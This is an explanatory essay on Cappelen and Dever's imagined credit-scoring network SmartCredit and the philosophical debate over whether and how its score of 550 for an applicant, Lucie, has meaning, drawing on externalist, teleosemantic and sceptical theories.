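# The SmartCredit example: does a credit-scoring AI's output have meaning?

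## Lucie's rejected mortgage and the questions it raises

SmartCredit is an imaginary artificial intelligence (AI) program that scores people who apply for loans. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, of the University of Hong Kong, and Josh Dever, of the University of Texas at Austin, invented it to ask whether the numbers and verdicts that real programs like it produce about people mean anything, and if so, what gives them that meaning. These questions belong to the philosophy of language, which studies how words and other signs come to be about things.

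In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a short open-access book published the year before ChatGPT was released, Cappelen and Dever set out to show that theories of meaning developed by philosophers for human speakers could help people understand AI systems. They also thought AI would expose a fault in those theories, which is that they rely too heavily on peculiarities of human beings. Their practical worry was that institutions already relied on AI to identify creditworthy borrowers, likely reoffenders, cancers and enemy combatants. Relying on a system in this way presupposes that it can track the feature in question, and Cappelen and Dever argued that the reliance would be easier to justify if AI systems could share human concepts.

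### The application and the bank's answers

In the story that opens the book, Lucie wants a mortgage to buy a house. She fills in a long form on her bank's website, and within minutes the bank turns her down without any employee looking at her case. SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550, and the bank treats anyone with that score as high risk.

Lucie asks what the number means. The bank replies that 550 is a credit score and represents how creditworthy she is, but this only repeats how the bank reads the number. The same three digits could be a room number, a price or an oven temperature, and nothing about their shape connects them to Lucie or to loans. So she asks what makes this 550 represent her creditworthiness.

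The bank then explains that SmartCredit is a neural network, a large set of small calculating units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds the results, applies a simple mathematical function to the sum and passes on a single number. SmartCredit has 10 layers of 128 neurons, 1,280 in all, and Lucie's file goes in as roughly 100,000 numbers. If every neuron in the first layer receives the whole file, that layer alone has about 12.8 million weights.

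If the bank printed out every one of them, along with every intermediate result, Lucie would have a complete record of how her file turned into 550, but she would still lack the explanation she came for. A human loan officer who refused her might mention two missed payments or an irregular income. The fact that the 47th neuron in the third layer passed on the value 0.82 is not that kind of reason, or at least nobody can tell by looking that it is.

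Cappelen and Dever sort Lucie's puzzlement into three questions, which in plain words are these:

- What does 550 mean?
- What makes it mean that?
- Which meaningful considerations led the system to it?

Most of the book is about what gives the number its meaning, which is a sensible focus. The bank's claim that 550 stands for poor creditworthiness is true only if there are facts that give the number that meaning. Lucie can learn which considerations counted against her only if something inside the system also has meaning, so she would need an account of how a system like this can mean anything.

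Mahant, in a review also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, points out that the book starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human words, then asks how they come to have them. Readers who doubt that the outputs really have these contents will first want an argument that they do. Cappelen and Dever voice such doubts through Alfred, an invented AI specialist who thinks the whole inquiry is a waste of time.

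### How SmartCredit came to give scores

Before training, SmartCredit's weights have arbitrary values, so it produces an arbitrary number for any file. The engineers collect many files for which they already have an answer they accept as correct. They run a file through the network, measure the gap between its output and the accepted answer, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the gap smaller. They repeat this over the whole collection many times, until the gaps are small, and then let the network score people for whom they have no answer yet. Nobody writes a rule about missed payments, and whatever the network has learned about borrowers is spread across its weights.

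All of this depends on where the accepted answers come from, which Cappelen and Dever describe in more than one way. In chapter 1, human assessors have already scored the files, and the network is trained to reproduce their scores. In chapter 5, where they try out a theory of meaning on the phrase "high risk", people have instead labelled each case by hand as high or low risk, and the network outputs probabilities for the labels. In one version of this second account, the cases are real borrowers, labelled according to whether they defaulted (failed to repay). In another, the trainers make up the cases.

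How SmartCredit was trained affects what its output could mean. Suppose the assessors of chapter 1 habitually marked down freelancers, although freelancers repaid as reliably as everyone else. A network that copied the assessors perfectly would give a reliable freelancer a low score. That score would be correct if it means that the assessors would rate her poorly, but if it means that she is likely to default, it would be wrong, and the network would have reproduced the assessors' prejudice. A network trained on actual defaults has a direct link to repayment that the copying network lacks. If the training cases were made up, any connection between the output and real defaults has to come from something other than borrowers' records, perhaps from what the trainers understood by "high risk". So anyone who holds that training fixes the meaning of 550, as Cappelen and Dever are inclined to, also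 has to say which training SmartCredit had.

### Content, reference and where they come from

A sentence, a thought or an output has content if it represents the world in a way that can be true or false. Cappelen and Dever contrast a sock with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The sock has a colour, a shape and a history, but it isn't about anything, so it makes no sense to call it false. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is about the tower, and it is true. Lucie is in effect asking whether her score of 550 has content, as the sentence does, or lacks it, like the sock.

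In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a largely admiring review of Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book, Mścisławski (2022) objects that they never try to outline what they mean by content, and that hidden assumptions may slip in as a result. The objection has some force, because Cappelen and Dever later allowed that an AI might have contents without truth conditions, and the book gives readers little help in deciding whether those would count. It matters less for the SmartCredit case, because the bank takes the output to mean that Lucie is high risk, and that claim is true or false in the ordinary way.

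Reference is narrower than content. It is the relation between an expression and the particular thing or property it is about. If someone calls "Lucie!" to a friend across a crowded room, the name refers to that friend, even if other women called Lucie turn round. The bank's reading of SmartCredit's output is right only if the output refers both to Lucie and to the property of being high risk.

Metasemantics is the study of what makes expressions mean what they do, rather than of what they mean. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) illustrates the difference with the word "boot", which in Canada means something worn on the foot and in Britain can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. A good dictionary records both facts, but it doesn't explain what it is about British and Canadian speakers that gives the word these different meanings.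 That is a metasemantic question, and so is Lucie's question about what makes 550 an assessment of her.

Philosophers answer such questions in two broadly opposed ways. One is externalism, the view that content depends partly on history, surroundings and community, and not only on what is inside the speaker or system. A student who overhears the name "Aristotle" and knows nothing else about the man can still ask who Aristotle was. Nothing in her head singles him out, but her question is about the right person because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. On this view, somebody could know everything about the inside of SmartCredit and still not know what 550 means.

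Internalism about AI, as used here, is the view that a system's internal computations determine its content and are where to look for it. The human counterpart is the view that a person understands the word "aunt" by connecting it in the right way with "sister", "parent" and "niece", regardless of which aunts she has met. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to treat chatbots as human, describes theories of this sort for language models, the programs behind chatbots. One is distributional semantics, which holds that a word gets its meaning from its relationships with other words. This suits a program trained on words, but it is less obvious how it would apply to SmartCredit, whose output is just a number.

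### A program that wears its meaning on its sleeve

Internalism is quite appealing at first because it seems to be correct for some programs. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a short program that tests whether a number is prime, meaning that it is greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. The simplest way to write such a program is to have it try one possible divisor after another. Given 91, it tries 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which all leave a remainder, then 7, which doesn't, and reports that 91 is not prime. Given 97, it finds no divisor and reports that 97 is prime.

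Someone who found this program with all its labels stripped off could work out what its output was about. The steps follow the definition of a prime number, so that to understand how the program reaches its answer is already to understand why the answer concerns primes. (An externalist might reply that even here the symbols stand for numbers only because people use them that way. But few would deny that the steps explain a great deal.)

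SmartCredit's steps explain much less. The system repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, and none of these operations follows the definition of creditworthiness or of anything else a bank cares about. A network with the same layers and the same kind of arithmetic could sort tumours into malignant and benign. Only the values of the weights and the source of the inputs would differ, and you couldn't tell which job the network does just by reading a list of its weights. Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of money to show how an object's inside can leave out what matters most about it. A chemist who analysed every molecule of a banknote's paper and ink would not find out what makes it worth twenty pounds, because that depends on a bank, a state and the habits of people who accept it.

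The comparison makes externalism understandable but does not prove it. Nobody can read "creditworthiness" off SmartCredit's weights, but that may only be because the weights are hard to read. There is also some evidence for internalism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites several lines of work suggesting that large neural models form structured internal representations that track aspects of the world, even when trained only to predict. It adds that such representations do not settle whether the models know or understand anything.

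Having the program print an English sentence would not help Lucie. Cappelen and Dever (2024) insist in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" does not thereby mean that Lucie is high risk. Getting from the words to the meaning takes a further, controversial argument, because the system might be using human words for contents of its own. An engineer could easily replace 550 with that sentence, or with a red light, without changing the calculation behind it. But the bank does need the human meaning, because it had a specific question about Lucie, in its own terms, and an output that meant something else would not answer it.

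### What the case leaves out

Cappelen and Dever set aside whether SmartCredit is conscious. They also set aside the best-known argument against machine understanding, the Chinese Room, which John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, using an English rulebook to match Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside took him for a fluent speaker, even though he understood no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Lucie can stay neutral about that, because she wants to know whether the score has a meaning, and it might have one even if nothing in the bank's computer understands it. *Technohybridism* (2026) surveys positions on AI and meaning, and places *Making AI Intelligible* among the accounts on which outputs can have content although the system has no mental states.

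Stone and Stojnić (2026) draw a similar distinction for chatbots in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They ask whether the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when the chatbot Claude produces it. They answer that it does, while reporting that many philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree, and they leave open the harder question of whether Claude itself means anything by it. SmartCredit is in one respect the harder case, because a chatbot's outputs at least look like English sentences, which people have long used, while "550" has no such settled use outside credit scoring.

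There are three competing answers. Cappelen and Dever hold that the output has content, and that facts outside the network, such as its training and purpose, help determine what that content is. A sceptic replies that the output has no content of its own and is only evidence about Lucie, as a dark cloud is evidence of rain. An internalist holds that if 550 means anything, we have to look for its meaning in the computations that produced it.

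## The externalist answer: meaning from training, data and purpose

Cappelen and Dever base their case for externalism on a comparison with people. A human brain is a network of neurons too complicated for anyone to follow, so people work out what a friend means from where she is, what has happened to her and whom she learned her words from, rather than by tracing the signals in her brain. Cappelen and Dever think the same approach should work for SmartCredit. If it does, the bank could know what 550 means without deciphering the system's weights.

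Philosophers developed the existing externalist theories for humans. These theories appeal to evolution, perception, naming ceremonies and the intention to speak as one's neighbours do, none of which SmartCredit has. Cappelen and Dever therefore take such a theory, remove whatever is peculiar to humans and see whether the rest applies to a machine, a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. It is hard to know how much to remove. Removing too little would rule out machines merely for being machines, while removing too much would leave only the claim that content depends on some relation to the surroundings, which explains nothing. There is usually more than one way to abstract from a theory, so they need a rule for choosing.

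### Whose knowledge counts

They adapt the rule from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one that credits him with the most knowledge. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, describes the example behind it. Emanuel thinks he can read people's characters and life stories from their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many beliefs that begin "She is ...". They are all false of Celia but, by coincidence, true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of.

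Emanuel's "she" refers to Celia. He knows by looking that a woman is standing in front of him, and that is knowledge about Celia, so an interpreter who maximizes his knowledge gets the right answer. An interpreter who tried to make most of his beliefs true would take "she" to refer to Elsie, which is absurd. His beliefs would be true of Elsie only by luck, so they would not be knowledge. Williamson concludes that causal links such as sight matter to reference because people gain knowledge through them.

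Cappelen and Dever change whose knowledge counts. They favor the theory of AI content that gives the most knowledge to interpreters, such as the bank, because the point of finding content in AI outputs is to learn from them. Here, "knowledge maximization" refers to this rule.

McGlynn accepts that causal links matter but thinks the appeal to knowledge adds nothing. He imagines Emanuel looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror. Now even "She is standing in front of me" is false, and Emanuel had no other belief of that sort, yet he still seems to be talking about Celia. Cappelen and Dever have a possible reply, because they use their rule to choose between general theories, not to interpret individual remarks. The theory that yields the most knowledge overall could still count the remark as being about Celia in an odd case where nobody knows anything. McGlynn's example is still a useful warning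 that a theory of content has to allow for outputs that are about Lucie but wrong.

### How training could anchor "high risk"

Cappelen and Dever divide "Lucie is high risk" into three parts: the property, the person, and the act of applying the property to the person. They use a different existing theory for each part. They don't endorse any of these theories, and mainly want to show that such tools exist.

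For the property, Cappelen and Dever turn to Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which describes how a chain of speakers can link a name to its bearer, as in the case of the student and Aristotle. The chain starts with a naming, such as parents naming a baby, which Kripke calls a baptism. Each new speaker then has to intend to use the name for whoever the previous speaker meant. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to his aardvark has started a new chain. They apply the same account to general words such as "zebra".

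Sainsbury (2025), in *“Adequate Ideas” and Proper Names*, likewise holds that a practice of using a name stays together because each user aims to use it as the others do. SmartCredit has no such aim. It never pointed at a risky borrower and named what it saw, and it did not adopt the phrase "high risk" from its programmers with the intention of meaning what they meant. So on Kripke's theory as it stands, the output would not refer to high risk.

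Cappelen and Dever keep only the effect of the baptism, which is to tie a sign to a part of the world so that later uses are about that part. They propose that training has this effect for SmartCredit. In the version with hand-labelled cases, a scoring function measures how far the outputs are from the labels and guides the changes to the weights. After enough rounds, the output is anchored to being high risk, because the engineers marked it against that property.

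The chain of use has a rough counterpart in copying. If someone trains a network on photographs of ducks in Oslo and emails it to Austin, the copy in Austin seems to be about ducks too. It is harder to say what a network is about if it recognized Pacific black ducks until another program, using a description of eiders, reweighted it to pick out eiders instead. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many such cases have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by decision as they get used to these systems.

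### Wrong labels and invented borrowers

Anchoring by labels is straightforward when the labels are correct. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who goes through old bank records and labels the defaulters high risk and everyone else low risk. Among thousands of cases, she mistakenly labels three people who repaid their loans, A, B and C, as high risk. If the anchor is the property shared by all the cases she labels high risk, it cannot be high risk, because A, B and C lack that property. It would have to be something like *being high risk or being A, B or C*. If the anchor is instead the property Pat meant to mark, it is still high risk despite her mistakes.

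Pat's intention also settles what the output means when training cases are invented. Suppose she wants more data, so she makes up some borrowers and labels them by her best judgement. There is no fact about whether an imaginary person would have repaid, so the cases under one label really share only the fact that Pat thinks of them as risky. But she meant to mark risk, and if her intention fixes the meaning, the output is about risk.

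The drawback of this solution is that the meaning may have little to do with what the network learned. If Pat shares the old assessors' prejudice against freelancers, the network's verdicts on reliable freelancers will again be false about risk but true about what Pat would think. A bank that read them as verdicts about what Pat would think might gain more knowledge, since the network copies Pat so faithfully. A crude count of known facts would therefore favour this reading, on which the prejudiced network is never wrong.

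Cappelen and Dever can answer that the bank doesn't care about Pat's opinions, and that the knowledge to maximize is the kind the system's users want. That seems right, but then the bank's interests mostly determine the meaning, and the amount of knowledge matters much less than the name of the rule suggests.

### Brier score or log loss

The engineers also have to choose how to score the outputs. In this version, SmartCredit gives probabilities, say 0.8 for high risk and 0.2 for low risk, so they can't just count right answers. One common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability of high risk and the label (1 for high risk, 0 for low). Another is the log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Lower scores are better on both measures.

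Cappelen and Dever work out the two penalties for a borrower who truly is high risk, but to whom the network gives a tiny probability of being so:

| Output | Brier score | Log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

The more extreme error raises the Brier penalty by less than 2 per cent and the log-loss penalty by 50 per cent. (Their printed Brier formula has one squared term per case, which would give 0.9801 and 0.998001. The worked figures add a second term for the low-risk probability and so come out twice as large, but the percentage increase is the same.)

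Cappelen and Dever then suppose that SmartCredit is bad at judging bitcoin speculators and often makes extreme errors about them. One theory of content could hold that the output means the simplest property SmartCredit predicts with a reliably low Brier score, and a rival theory could use log loss instead. They suppose that the output means *high risk* on the first theory and *either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk applicant who isn't one* on the second. They propose using knowledge maximization to choose between these readings. The second may be better if many applicants speculate in bitcoin, because it makes more of the outputs true, but the first is better if few do, because "high risk" is more informative for the bank.

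They stipulate this split between the theories rather than derive it. The split would arise only if most of the errors ran in one direction. If the output meant *bitcoin speculator, or high risk without being one*, it would be just as badly wrong, and often worse, when the network confidently rated a speculator low risk.

The two scores also agree more than the example suggests. If the network cannot tell apart a large group of borrowers, 30 per cent of whom default, it outputs the same probability *p* for each. With one squared term per case, the average Brier score is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which simplifies to *p*² − 0.6*p* + 0.3 and is lowest at *p* = 0.3. The average log loss is −0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest where 0.3/*p* equals 0.7/(1 − *p*), also at *p* = 0.3. A network that outputs the true probabilities therefore does best on both scores, and the scores can favour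 different outputs only among those that miss the true probabilities.

Other scoring functions can make a bigger difference. If the engineers penalized the gap without squaring it, the average penalty for the same group would be 0.3 + 0.4*p*, and the network would do best by outputting 0 for everyone in it. Its output would then be a guess at the more likely label, not a probability of default. So Cappelen and Dever are right that the scoring function can affect what an output means, although Brier score and log loss are not the best pair to show it.

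### How the output could be about Lucie

Nothing in the network corresponds to the name "Lucie". The network takes in a long list of data and rates whoever the data describe, so perhaps its output means only that someone who fits these data is high risk, and the bank identifies that person as Lucie. Cappelen and Dever find this worrying because the list is too long for anyone to check. If a few items are wrong, Lucie doesn't fit all the data, and possibly nobody does.

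They look for a solution in the theory of mental files. A mental file is a bundle of information that a thinker keeps about one thing. A file is about Lucie because its information comes from her in the right way, even if it describes her badly. In his 1973 paper "The Causal Theory of Names", Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a set of course notes on that paper, illustrates the idea with an example of his. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people mistake him for the youth and call him Turnip. The younger people pick up the name, and eventually the old people die.

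Evans thought the name could now refer to either man, depending on how much the old people passed on about the youth. If they passed on almost nothing, nearly everything the others associate with "Turnip" comes from the hermit, and it has become his name. If they passed on many stories, the youth may still be the dominant source, and the others would admit, once they knew the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

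Credit files can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an agency has merged Lucie's record with that of another woman, Lucia. The address, the salary and the mortgage form are Lucie's, but two defaults and a court judgment are Lucia's, and these bring the score down to 550. Most of the items come from Lucie, but Evans did not think that dominance was just a matter of counting. If the items that matter most are the ones that lowered the score, the output is about Lucia. It may even be true, in which case the bank has refused Lucie because of a true statement about Lucia.

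That can't be how the bank or Lucie understands the refusal. She wants to complain that the output is about her and is false. Cappelen and Dever can accept this complaint, because they hold that the dominant source depends partly on what the interpreters care about, and the bank ran the file to find out about the woman who had applied.

Their formula for this kind of reference needs amending. It covers information given to the system "in the training stage", but Lucie's data arrive only when she applies, long after training. The obvious amendment is to say that a score is about whoever is the dominant source of the data behind it. Training would then only fix what "high risk" refers to, which would be the same for every applicant.

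Measuring dominance is a harder problem. Cappelen and Dever want to do it by knowledge maximization, and Al-Khalfa (2025), in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, tests several versions of that idea for ordinary names. In one case, a speaker who has met Jones at the market sees Smith raking leaves the next day and mistakes him for Jones. "Jones" still refers to Jones. But in a toy set of eight sentences that the speaker accepts, four express knowledge if "Jones" means Jones and six do if it means Smith, so counting sentences picks Smith, the wrong referent. Counting distinct known facts instead correctly favors Jones, by four to two, but that method fails in other cases.

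Al-Khalfa also tries both methods on "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island after Marco Polo misunderstood the name. Counting sentences gives the wrong answer soon after the mistake, and counting facts does so decades later. These tests don't refute the proposal directly, because they concern the speaker's knowledge and Cappelen and Dever care about the interpreter's. But a bank with a mixed file faces much the same difficulty, since reading the output as being about Lucia might give the bank one more piece of knowledge and still be wrong.

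### Applying the property to the person

To claim that Lucie is high risk, someone has to apply that property to her, not just list the two together. Philosophers call this predication. Cappelen and Dever draw on Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who both treat predication as something a thinker does. Soames takes the act to be basic and offers no analysis of it. Hanks describes it as sorting, so that predicating green of a thing means grouping it with other green things, in speech, in thought or by hand. He thinks even insects can do this. Trainers can use sugar rewards to teach sniffer wasps to find explosives, and in his view a wasp that flies to an object predicates of it the property of smelling like TNT.

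SmartCredit sorts applicants, but sorting is not enough for predication, since a sieve sorts gravel without making claims about it. Cappelen and Dever therefore add a condition from teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by what a state is for. An act is predication, they suggest, if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. In the wasp's case, that action is looking for sugar where it has landed, and in SmartCredit's, it is the bank's refusal of the loan.

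Hanks thinks that anyone who predicates is already committed to a claim, while Soames thinks people can predicate without commitment, as when they imagine a white wall as red. Soames's view seems to suit SmartCredit better, because an engineer can test the network on an invented file and get an output of the usual kind without her or the bank making a claim about anyone's finances.

If function matters, an externalist has to say whose purpose supplies it. Cappelen and Dever list three candidates. The first is the designers' purpose, presumably to rate creditworthiness. The second is the system's own survival, or whatever corresponds to survival in a program, perhaps continued use by banks. The third is the purpose of the humans and the AI taken together, which here might be sound lending. Cappelen and Dever leave the choice open and say only that knowledge maximization should guide it.

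Cappelen and Dever name Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, but do not use her theory in detail. Her theory would have helped them here, because it gives the user of a signal a definite part in fixing what the signal means. In "Biosemantics" (1989), Millikan discusses how beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, so that other beavers take cover. She argues that the slap means danger because taking cover benefits the other beavers only when there is danger. It does not matter exactly what sets off the slap, and many slaps may be false alarms, as long as slaps have been right often enough for beavers to keep responding to them.

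In SmartCredit's case, the bank plays the role of the listening beavers. It responds to 550 by refusing the loan. The refusal serves its purpose of avoiding losses when the applicant is likely enough to default, so 550 means that she is likely enough to default. This holds even if Pat invented half the training cases, as long as the bank keeps using the score because refusing low scorers has reduced its losses. SmartCredit has no such record on its first day, but Millikan allows that a new device can get a function from its makers' purposes, which would let the score have meaning even then.

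### Two banks, one network

If use helps to fix meaning, the same output could mean different things in different banks. Cappelen and Dever use the example of bitcoin speculators to argue for this. They say that a bank that never lends to speculators has reason to read the output as *high risk*, while a bank without that policy has some reason to prefer *bitcoin speculator or high risk*. Their argument about the first bank is weak. They hold that *bitcoin speculator or high risk* would be a poor reason to refuse Lucie, but a bank that turns away both groups could refuse her for that reason. If it also knows that she does not speculate, it can infer that she is high risk.

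Millikan's theory leads to a similar result more directly. Suppose two banks lease the same trained network. At the standard interest rate, both lose money on borrowers whose chance of default is above 10 per cent. The first bank refuses anyone who scores 550. The second offers them a loan at a higher rate, which covers its losses as long as their chance of default is no more than 20 per cent. Lucie, whose real chance of default is 30 per cent, applies to both banks and scores 550 at each. Her score at the first bank means that her chance of default is above 10 per cent, which is true, while the same score at the second means that it is between 10 and 20 per cent, which is false.

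An externalist may accept this as readily as the fact that "boot" means different things in Canada and Britain. But then the second bank could make its next 550 about Lucie true just by changing its lending policy, with no change in her finances or the network. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to say that training overrides use in determining what the score means. In that case 550 means the same at both banks, and the second bank has been misreading it.

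## Rival answers: evidence without meaning, borrowed meaning and unknown meaning

An externalist assumes that a score of 550 means something, whether training or use decides its meaning. Alfred, an AI specialist invented by Cappelen and Dever, disagrees because he thinks that only people mean things and that programs like SmartCredit are tools they use.

### Alfred and the hammer

Alfred's example is SkinVision, a phone app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. When people say the app told them a mole was dangerous, Alfred thinks they are speaking loosely, as they do when they say a car doesn't want to start. He thinks that if anyone makes a claim about the mole, it is the doctor who passes on the result or the programmer who wrote the app.

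People usually take back loose talk when pressed. Someone who says at 3:02 that it is three o'clock, for example, will take it back if a listener needs the exact time. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use this test, among others, to argue that people speak literally when they say that ChatGPT understands a question. A banker would probably take back "SmartCredit thinks Lucie is high risk" if pressed. She would be less ready to take back "SmartCredit rated Lucie as high risk", which is what she would tell an auditor. So Alfred may be right about "thinks" even if the rating has a meaning.

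A human speaker is also hard to find in Lucie's case. No employee looked at her application, and the engineers finished their work before she applied, so none of them has said or thought anything about her. Alfred could answer that the bank spoke in advance, by adopting a rule that anyone who scores 550 counts as high risk. In the same way, a railway company decides once what a red signal means, rather than deciding again for each train. But on this version of his view, the score does have a meaning, borrowed from the bank.

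Cappelen and Dever argue that a programmer can't give an output any meaning she likes just by declaring it. They imagine a programmer who relabels the outputs of SkinVision, an app that examines moles, as murder verdicts. The app works exactly as before, and nobody would think it had begun to detect murderers.

That still leaves a large role for people's intentions. On one of Cappelen and Dever's proposals, what Pat had in mind when she labelled the old bank records settled what SmartCredit's output meant. But Pat's labels shaped the network's weights, while the other programmer changed only the words on the screen. Alfred might deny that this difference matters. If a mechanic swapped the labels on a car's fuel and temperature gauges, a driver could reasonably complain that the temperature reading was wrong. Alfred could likewise insist that the relabelled app does accuse patients of murder,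 and that its accusations are very unreliable.

Alfred also compares AI systems with hammers, which work without meaning anything. But carpenters don't use a hammer to find out whether something is true, whereas a bank that relies on Lucie's score of 550 comes to believe something about her, and that belief may be mistaken. SmartCredit is more like a thermometer, which is also a tool but gives readings that can be right or wrong. Cappelen and Dever object to dismissing ChatGPT as "just autocomplete". Michael Jordan was a basketball player, they point out, but it does not follow that he was *just* a basketball player. The same objection applies to Alfred's claim that SmartCredit is just a tool.

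### Derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and the idea that it can be borrowed is much older than SmartCredit. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three remarks about thirst. If he says he is thirsty after a day without a drink, he is reporting a real state of mind, which involves a desire to drink. If he says his lawn is thirsty, he is speaking figuratively. If he says a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty", he is speaking literally, but the sentence has that meaning only because French speakers use it that way. Searle called the intentionality of his thirst intrinsic and that of the French sentence derived.

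On this view, 550 would be like the French sentence. That would suit the bank, because sentences with borrowed meaning can still be true or false. It would also suit most externalists, who already think the score gets its meaning from outside the network. The remaining dispute is whether borrowed meaning is inferior to human meaning.

Cappelen and Dever argue that borrowed meaning doesn't set AI apart, because humans borrow meaning too. They imagine Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She became able to think about quarks by learning the words, and her thought is about quarks because the words already were. They suggest that even the beliefs she forms by looking around have their content because evolution selected her perceptual systems to represent certain things. If an outside origin makes meaning derived, then Alex's is derived too, yet nobody concludes that she has no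 beliefs. Their 2021 book had contrasted AI systems, which people make on purpose, with humans, whom nobody made on purpose. Mścisławski objects that this claim about humans is a very strong ontological assumption, and without it humans and machines would look even more alike.

Searle has an answer to the point about evolution, since he said his distinction had nothing to do with whether content depends on a thinker's surroundings. French speakers already have thoughts when they give a sentence its meaning, but evolution has no thoughts from which Alex could borrow meaning. If all meaning were borrowed from someone who already had some, there could never have been any. Cappelen and Dever reply that they see no principled way to draw the distinction so that humans fall on one side and language models on the other.

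SmartCredit's output could have meaning even if SmartCredit has no beliefs. The philosopher Emma Borg holds that the outputs of language models are meaningful even though the models have no original intentionality, and one could say the same of a credit score. But if the score's meaning is borrowed, it has to come from someone in particular. The assessors, the engineers and the bank may all understand "high risk" differently, and the idea of borrowed meaning, or derived intentionality, doesn't help us choose between them.

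The last chapter of the 2021 book suggests a way to avoid borrowed meaning altogether. Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a mind can extend into the tools a person relies on, such as a notebook used by someone with a failing memory. If SmartCredit were part of its users' minds, asking what 550 means would be asking about the content of their own thoughts. Mścisławski replies that settling the content of an extended mind is different from understanding what its extensions operate on. The notebook comparison supports him, because the notebook's owner can read what he wrote in it, while nobody at the bank can read SmartCredit's weights.

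### What arguments about chatbots imply for a scorer

Chatbots might borrow meaning from the history of the words they were trained on. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but he has said something about Peano, much as the student who overheard "Aristotle" could ask about Aristotle. The ants have said nothing, because they don't belong to a community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to such a community, and whether it could have the minimal intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this externalist view of reference but doubt that words can refer without speakers' intentions.

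SmartCredit has a much weaker claim than a chatbot to belong to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen count chatbots as members mainly because chatbots speak and interact in ordinary ways, while SmartCredit reads files and returns numbers. Its labels came from people who use the phrase "high risk" normally, but the network received each label as a 1 or a 0, so any link to the history of the phrase depends on the engineers who chose that code. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the standard externalist theories may apply to language models with little change. For a scorer, it is more plausible that somebody has to adapt the theories first, as the 2021 book holds.

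Cappelen and Dever now start their discussion of chatbots from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, rather than from theories of meaning. They infer from this that it knows what words mean, has beliefs and goals, and performs actions. They are far more confident of the observation than of any philosophical theory. Stone and Stojnić find the programme interesting and important, but hold that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which makes the starting point look less secure.

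The new approach doesn't help much with SmartCredit. Nobody can ask SmartCredit a follow-up question, correct it or get it to explain itself, so there is no comparable observation to start from. Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote that when it isn't obvious what an AI means, people may have to fall back on controversial theories of metasemantics. Lucie's score is such a case, so their older arguments are still relevant to it.

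### Evidence without meaning

A sceptic who stops looking for a human speaker can still deny that the score of 550 means anything. On this view, which Cappelen and Dever call No-Content-Just-Evidence, the score is only a sign of risk, as smoke is a sign of fire.

The bank could run its business on this view. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants would default, and that SmartCredit gives a score of 550 or less to 60 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, 60 who would default and 90 who wouldn't then get a low score. The chance of default among low scorers is 60 in 150, or 40 per cent, four times the average. The bank can refuse them for that reason without asking what the number means.

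But if 550 is only a sign, nobody can call it false. Paul Grice drew the relevant distinction in "Meaning" (1957). If a patient turns out not to have measles, his spots didn't mean measles. But three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted and there are seats left. If Lucie's score is like the spots, she can complain that the bank drew a false conclusion from it, but not that the score itself was false.

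Cappelen and Dever also object that the score may be poor evidence. They appeal to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a neural network give a completely different answer. In one example, a network that had correctly classified a photograph of a panda labelled it a gibbon after researchers altered the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. If changing some of the 100,000 numbers in a file by a few pence could turn a good score into 550, SmartCredit would not seem to be responding to risk itself. It might be tracking some unknown property, S, that happened to coincide with high risk among the past borrowers in its training data. That coincidence would give the bank no reason to think that S and high risk also go together in Lucie's case.

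But the bank can look for such a reason. Engineers normally hold back some of their records during training and test the network on them afterwards. If SmartCredit does as well on 10,000 new borrowers as on those it was trained on, luck is a poor explanation of the match between S and default. The bank would then have good grounds to trust the score for similar applicants, even if it never found out what S was. A few perturbed files would not change this, just as a forest ranger who sees smoke should still call the fire brigade even though a fog machine can produce something that looks the same.

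The test provides little reassurance about people who apply in very different conditions, such as after a sharp rise in interest rates. It also doesn't cover applicants who tamper with their files to get a better score, as someone who badly wants a mortgage might.

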